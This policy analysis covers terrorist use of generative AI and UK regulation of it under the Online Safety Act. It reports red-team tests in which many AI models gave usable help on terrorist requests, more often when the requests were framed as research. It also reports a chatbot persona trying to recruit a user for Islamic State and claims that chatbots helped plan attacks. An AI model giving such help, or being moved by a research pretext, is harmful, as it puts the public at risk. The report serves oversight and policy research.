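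Adoption has been uneven, as one of the best-known examples shows. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an essay for the Hudson Institute, describe how supporters then argued over whether they could use tools trained on the data of "disbelievers". Supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on depicting living beings. More bulletins appeared in May, but Wells notes that they never became an established method.

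Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan encouraged its supporters to use AI. In June 2025 its magazine, Voice of Khorasan, called this a personal religious duty, but the publishers soon withdrew that description. Its advice was fairly banal and included using chatbots to come up with ideas for halal businesses. Broekaert and Clarke thought the advice showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

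Wells also compared terrorists with organised criminals, who have used AI much more for fraud, deepfakes and cybercrime. The comparison weakens some explanations for terrorists' slow adoption. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of skill or money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Moderation is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have to block AI-made propaganda while letting through plenty of the ordinary kind. Old, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI, so age and hierarchy cannot fully explain the delay. Ideology may matter more, because criminals have few scruples about which tools they use. Terrorists may also find that their existing methods work well enough.

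Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI propaganda had brought Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits. But they warned that small gains can add up, and that even a handful of new supporters can be dangerous. They also thought it highly likely that Islamic State or its supporters would use bot networks to spread propaganda on a large scale. They quoted Hadley's 2025 remark about tens of thousands of accounts in support, so their forecast is not entirely independent of his.

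### Signs of faster adoption

The evidence for faster adoption is mostly about planning attacks, not propaganda. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They said the group used AI in combat and in its daily operations, and had started using it years earlier. *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools For Al-Qaeda* (Prior, 2026), which appears to cover the same research, reports that Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks, design explosive devices and improve its security.

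This seriously challenges the view that adoption has been slow, because it concerns an established organisation rather than a few isolated enthusiasts. The evidence relies on the memories of former members, who may overstate or misunderstand what the AI contributed. But Juelich conducted some of these interviews at about the time Hadley said there had been no big shift.

Both accounts could be accurate. Tech Against Terrorism monitors material that extremists publish, and propaganda has to be visible to work. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers usually learn about them only from an arrest, a leak or a former member. Open monitoring is therefore good evidence that AI has not transformed propaganda, but much weaker evidence about its use in planning. Broekaert and Clarke similarly say that the small number of documented plots reflects how little researchers can see.

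Police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025 and found ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to write a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing in May 2025. Wells examined the Finnish case and two American ones, and found none in which AI had clearly provided something the person would have struggled to get elsewhere. At least two of the three did not clearly count as terrorism.

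By late 2026 some researchers described extremists' use of AI as normal. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) call it "increasingly embedded" in terrorism and violent extremism. Subrahmanian (2026) is more guarded in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expecting AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but not to transform terrorism overnight.

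Hadley's concern had by then moved from propaganda to chatbots that help attackers. His organisation sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 AI models, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" results, as Prior reports. The figure rose to 42% when the researchers claimed the requests were for research. In a later round, three in five of more than 130 models failed the organisation's safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The test was strict, since a model failed if it gave a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. As with the Gab chatbots, these results show what is available to terrorists but not how many of them use it.

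Hadley accepted in July 2026 that a determined person could find most of this information anyway. But he argued that AI changes how quickly, easily and completely people can get it, and that a "bomb-making coach" is very different from a manual. He also said it was "only a matter of time" before chatbots became a significant part of the problem of young people being radicalised. This was more cautious than his February 2024 claim that the threat was already clear.

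Prior also quotes specialists who doubted that the coach would change the outcome much. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online extremism, said there was not necessarily evidence that AI was causing more people to become terrorists, although it could speed up the process by validating their grievances. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, expected more attacks to involve AI but thought it unlikely to make them more successful.

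More cases will probably appear even if AI gives terrorists no new abilities, because hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. Wells warned about this in 2025. An attacker who asks a chatbot a question might have typed the same question into a search engine five years earlier. To show that AI had made an attack possible or deadlier, investigators would need to find out what the chatbot supplied and whether the attacker could have managed without it.

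## What Hadley asked of AI developers and governments

### Requests to AI developers

Hadley's clearest request to AI developers was to tell the public how people misuse their models. He made it in 2024, when OpenAI published *AI and Covert Influence Operations: Latest Trends*, its first such report. Hadley welcomed the company's "recognition that their service is vulnerable" to terrorists and violent extremists. He praised OpenAI for using its own technology to stop the abuse and said in Tech Against Terrorism's statement that he hoped other platforms would do the same. The organisation also called on the rest of the industry to publish similar reports.

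OpenAI's report was about covert influence operations, so it offered limited evidence on terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism connected the two by arguing that terrorists also deceive people, for example with automated chatbots that repeat extremist views. There is still a good case for similar reports on terrorism, because a company can usually see chatbot conversations that outside analysts cannot. A useful report would include how many accounts the company closed, what their users wanted and whether the model helped them. But as long as reporting is voluntary, a company can leave out embarrassing cases.

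Developers can take two other steps that Hadley did not mention in his comment on OpenAI or in his February 2024 comment to WIRED. One is red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a model so that the developer can fix its weaknesses. Terrorism specialists can try things that general testers would miss. Tech Against Terrorism's submission to Ofcom described a collection of over 520 phrases and 160 images linked to 14 organisations banned in the UK, including coded expressions of support. Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 test of AI models was red-teaming of a sort, although it tested the models from outside the companies and after their release.

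The other step is for companies to share indicators of misuse, such as the account names or patterns of requests that led them to ban someone. This would work a little like hash-sharing, with one company's discovery helping the others. It would also carry a greater risk to privacy, since one company's mistaken warning about a user could affect how other services treat that person.

None of this helps much when extremists run an open-source model on their own computers. The developer never sees their requests, so it has no account to close, no indicators to share and nothing to report. Red-teaming can make the model safer before release, but users can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. In its statement on OpenAI, Tech Against Terrorism noted the IWF's concern about offline language models in child sexual abuse cases but did not propose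 a solution.

### The call for legislation

According to Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley told WIRED in February 2024 that chatbots with extremist instructions showed the need for "robust content moderation in generative AI, bolstered by comprehensive legislation". He did not name a country or a law, or say whether the legal duty should fall on the company that built the language model, the one that gave it extremist instructions or the platform where people shared its output. The UK had passed the Online Safety Act less than four months earlier, but the quotation does not show whether Hadley thought it was enough.

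The lack of detail matters because his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, had strongly criticised an earlier version of the same law. Days after the government published the draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, the group complained that the bill defined terrorism content as content that leads to a terrorist offence. It called this definition circular and said it would not help a company decide what to remove. It also feared that smaller platforms would be unable to cope and might leave the UK.

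Tech Against Terrorism's *Written evidence to the Draft Online Safety Bill (Joint Committee)'s inquiry* (2021) argued that the Bill undermined the rule of law by leaving private companies to judge what was illegal, which was a job for democratic institutions and courts. The organisation warned that companies that feared penalties would remove too much content, and that the Bill would push platforms towards automated tools that were too crude to judge context and too expensive for many small companies. It wanted private messages left out of the Bill, or at least exempt from the duties to limit illegal content.

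Despite the criticisms in its evidence, Tech Against Terrorism liked the requirement for companies to assess their own risks and the absence of a fixed deadline for removals. It also asked the government to keep funding support for small platforms, and gave its own work as an example. Small platforms probably did need the help, but the organisation had an obvious interest in saying so.

Hadley was much more positive about EU law when he addressed the UN in October 2023. He said that the EU's terrorist content regulation was "clear in scope" and included protections for fundamental freedoms, and that the Digital Services Act, the EU's broader law on online platforms, could also set a good precedent. He compared both to the EU's data protection law, which other countries have copied. At the time, the European Commission was funding his organisation's work on the terrorist content regulation.

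That regulation gives a platform one hour to remove an item after a national authority orders it to. In 2021 Tech Against Terrorism had said that short deadlines threatened free expression and that most small and medium-sized platforms could not meet them, and it had listed the EU among the places that imposed them. Hadley did not mention the deadline at the UN. The EU system addresses one of the 2021 objections, because a public authority issues the order and the company does not have to judge the law alone, but it does not solve the problem for a small company with nobody on duty at night.

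### How the Online Safety Act deals with terrorism content

The Online Safety Act mainly covers user-to-user services, where people can encounter material that other users have shared, and search services. Terrorism content is "priority illegal content", the category for which services have the strongest duties, and Ofcom can enforce those duties. In practice, the system works like this:

1. A service assesses the risk that people will use it for terrorism, with the help of Ofcom's Register of Risks.
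2. It sets up systems in proportion to that risk.
3. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend particular measures. A service can choose other measures if it can show that they work equally well.
4. When moderators look at an item, they ask whether there are reasonable grounds to infer that it amounts to an offence.
5. Ofcom monitors services and can fine those that fail in their duties.

A service that follows all the relevant measures in the codes automatically counts as complying with the duty, according to the UK government's explanatory memorandum *Shared EM to for Crisis Response Measures*. A service can use its own methods instead, but it then has to prove that they are good enough. The first codes came into force in March 2025.

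Ofcom also deals with some large platforms directly. In October 2026, for example, X gave Ofcom the first of a series of quarterly reports on how the platform responds when users flag suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026).

Generative AI fits only partly into this system. If an AI model writes a message urging people to join Islamic State, the Act's requirements depend on where somebody reads it.

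| Where the message appears | Position under the Act as passed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| In another user's post on social media | The platform has the same duties as for any other post |
| In search results | The search service's duties apply |
| In a chatbot's private reply to one user | Often outside the Act, unless the chatbot also searches the web or the service lets users share material |
| On the computer of a person running their own model | No online service is involved, although the person may commit an offence |

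The law therefore always covered AI-made propaganda on social media. The main gap was chatbot conversations, and Hadley's concern later shifted to them.

### Jonathan Hall's argument

A month before Hadley's comment to WIRED, Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews the UK's terrorism legislation, had identified another problem. "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences," he wrote, and it was hard to identify a person legally responsible when a chatbot encouraged terrorism. He considered the Online Safety Act "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI".

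Hall had tried character.ai, a website where people can create and talk to chatbots. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* reports that a chatbot playing a senior Islamic State leader tried to recruit him. Hall pointed out that the site's terms banned users from submitting terrorist content but did not cover what the chatbots produced. The company replied that its terms forbade extremism and that its products should never encourage people to harm others.

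The difficulty affects the duties of online services as well as prosecutions, because under the Act content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence. Encouraging terrorism, for instance, requires somebody to publish a statement and to intend its effect or be reckless about it. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the service, when a bot produces the content, to consider the conduct and state of mind of whoever it can assume controls the bot. That works when a person programs a bot to post propaganda, but it is much less clear who controls a character that an anonymous user has described in a few lines and a company's model then plays.

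Hall wanted laws that could, in the worst cases, apply to the technology companies behind such chatbots. In an annex on generative AI to *Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in 2025, he weighed the case for and against banning AI tools designed to create terrorism content or stir up racial hatred. Parliament was considering a similar offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Such a ban could cover a model on somebody's own computer, where neither the developer nor Ofcom can see it. But it would be hard to draft because, as Gab's chatbots showed, the difference between an ordinary chatbot and an extremist one may be only a page of written instructions.

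### What Ofcom did with the organisation's evidence

The warnings affected UK policy most clearly through Ofcom, though the evidence concerns Tech Against Terrorism more than Hadley personally.

On 29 November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism met Ofcom to discuss the regulator's first proposals under the Act. Ofcom asked for its expertise on the terrorism chapter of the Register of Risks, the draft codes and the guidance on judging whether content is illegal. The organisation replied in writing in February 2024. It put generative AI at the top of its list of concerns and rated the risk "High", as it did for terrorist-operated websites and messaging platforms. It rated file-sharing services "Medium", although they received most of the TCAP's alerts.

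The rating seems to have been about the future, because according to the same submission there was little evidence that terrorists were using generative AI systematically. Ofcom may have seen more than the public can, since three consecutive paragraphs in the section on generative AI are confidential.

The submission contained two requests for Ofcom: to consider adding terrorists' use of generative AI to the Register, and to consider using the codes to require services to reduce the risk. The first was easy to act on, but the second included no specific measure for services that Ofcom could accept or reject.

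Ofcom published its decisions on 16 December 2024. In an annex to *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), Ofcom says it drew on Tech Against Terrorism's evidence when it expanded the Register's discussion of how people use generative AI to make terrorism content. This is direct proof that the evidence influenced Ofcom, but the change was small. Ofcom listed it as a clarification, separately from new evidence on risk factors, and reserved the annex for points that needed no substantial additions to its main statement. The added commentary was about creating content, whereas Tech Against Terrorism had also warned about spreading propaganda, evading moderation and planning attacks.

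The influence is less clear elsewhere. Ofcom added more about generative AI throughout the Register, but said that various organisations had raised the subject. It also added searching for user-generated content as a risk factor for terrorism, as Tech Against Terrorism had suggested, but didn't credit anyone in particular. Hall, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and others had commented on the same chapter.

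The second request appears to have had no direct result. The government says the first codes contain general measures and additional ones for particular harms, including terrorism, but it mentions none specifically for generative AI. The general measures apply to an AI-made poster like any other, so a platform still has to deal with it. A service that reads the Register should also now consider AI-made terrorism content when it assesses its risks.

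### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

Ofcom's next proposals on terrorism relied on older technology. In June 2025 it proposed that services use hash-matching to detect terrorism content, as Turner reports in *Tech Platforms Face New Ofcom Demands to Block Harmful Content*. It also wanted platforms to plan for surges of illegal material during a crisis, and to stop recommending possibly illegal posts until somebody had checked them. The last two measures would help against a flood of AI-made propaganda even if none of it matched a known file.

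The proposal was for perceptual hash matching. It covered large services with a medium or high risk of terrorism content, and high-risk file-storage and file-sharing services of any size, according to a summary by the Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation.

On 16 November 2026 the government laid the amended codes before Parliament. Their recommendations include hash-matching for terrorist material. Either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the codes and the measures take effect 21 days later, so they cannot be in force before mid-January 2027. The minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), does not mention any measure specific to generative AI. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using automated detection against a wider range of harms.

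The government's press release, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), made the change sound stricter than it is. It says that services "will also have to" use the technology against terrorist material on "all other platforms". But codes only recommend measures, and the 2025 proposal did not cover every platform.

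Some small services could still struggle. Baker (2026), posting on the Open Rights Group's social media server, predicted that many would have to install the technology, block UK users or ignore the fines. He said the measure applies to all file-sharing platforms, but the 2025 proposal covered only those at high risk. Terrorists favour small file-sharing services, though, so a service with few staff could easily fall into the high-risk group.

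Tech Against Terrorism had expressed similar fears about small platforms in 2021. By 2024 it was more positive about hash-matching, especially when platforms could use a database like the one it was building. Shared databases lower costs for small companies, but they also give the organisation a stake in the policy. Ofcom has chosen hash-matching, which Hadley said generative AI could destroy, as a main defence against terrorist content.

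The move to regulate chatbots began with a scandal unrelated to terrorism, in which people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with this because of the way the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. The government promised to make all AI chatbot providers follow the Act's illegal content duties. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) describes an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that the government proposed in March 2026, which would let ministers change the Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The timing and the stated reasons suggest that the Grok scandal prompted these steps, and nothing in this sequence suggests that Hadley's warnings did.

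The amendment was very broad. A new section 216A would let ministers amend "any" provision of the Act, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Note on Future Online Safety Regulation*, which Hall wrote the day after the government announced the amendment. The changes would have to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. That could include a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack, as well as one that writes propaganda. But the power would not itself place any duty on chatbot companies, because ministers would still have to write the rules.

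Hall did not oppose the power outright, since technology changes faster than Parliament can pass laws, but he worried about scrutiny. Each House would have a single vote on a set of rules that it could not amend, and MPs might have to rely on briefings from the government or lobbyists. Hall thought the wording was wide enough to let ministers create new criminal offences, and he suggested ruling that out.

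Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that the resulting rules could be too narrow in another way. Rules made under a crime bill must concern illegal activity, but chatbots can also damage people's mental health or encourage dependence. A chatbot that steadily affirms a lonely user's grievances without breaking any law might remain outside the rules. Hall was also doubtful about enforcement, because a company may ignore its duties, and Ofcom then has to notice, decide to act and see the case through.

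### The free-expression objection

Wider duties also increase the risk that companies will remove lawful speech. In its response to Ofcom's first consultation, the Open Rights Group argued that penalties pushed companies to remove content quickly at the expense of accuracy. Most moderators, even well-trained ones, are not lawyers, and terrorism law is difficult to apply to a short post.

The objection became more pressing when the government banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in 2025. Open Rights Group's *Human rights defenders raise concerns that Online Safety Act will lead to censorship of Palestine protest* describes a letter in which campaigners and academics warned Ofcom and four technology companies that platforms might remove posts that supported Palestinians or merely discussed the ban. Open Rights Group's *Palestine Action ruling* adds that users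 who believe a platform has wrongly removed their posts can appeal only to the platform itself.

Tech Against Terrorism agreed with part of this objection. It told Ofcom that the offence of encouraging terrorism was too broad for platforms to apply on a large scale. It thought one of Ofcom's examples, a post urging people to copy historical figures who had used violence for political ends, could cover legitimate speech. It also warned that rules on instructional material could affect hunters, scientists and people sharing advice on making Molotov cocktails to defend Ukraine.

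Yet it wanted Ofcom to be stricter about banned organisations. It proposed treating all their official propaganda as illegal, even a cooking recipe from an Islamic State magazine. It also suggested that any account using a banned group's symbols be treated as if the group ran it, because platforms can rarely tell members from supporters. This would simplify moderators' work, but the rule could apply to a journalist or historian who displays a flag, unless the platform considers the context.

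At the UN in October 2023, Hadley asked what the point of fighting terrorists online would be if "we erode our own hard won freedoms". He argued that three things should limit what platforms remove: respect for rights, a narrow focus on official material from designated groups, and openness by both platforms and governments.

A narrow focus protects many people whose posts are only offensive or extreme. But it depends on governments' lists of terrorist groups, so it offers little protection when people dispute whether a group belongs on a list. Publishing figures on removals can expose a pattern of mistakes, but users would need an independent appeal to get their posts restored. Such an appeal would also fit the organisation's 2021 argument that courts should decide what is illegal.

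Hadley's narrow focus is also hard to reconcile with his warnings about AI, because much of the AI propaganda his organisation found came from supporters. Platforms that removed only official material would leave much of this propaganda online. To remove more, moderators or software would have to make the difficult judgements about unofficial speech that he wanted to avoid.
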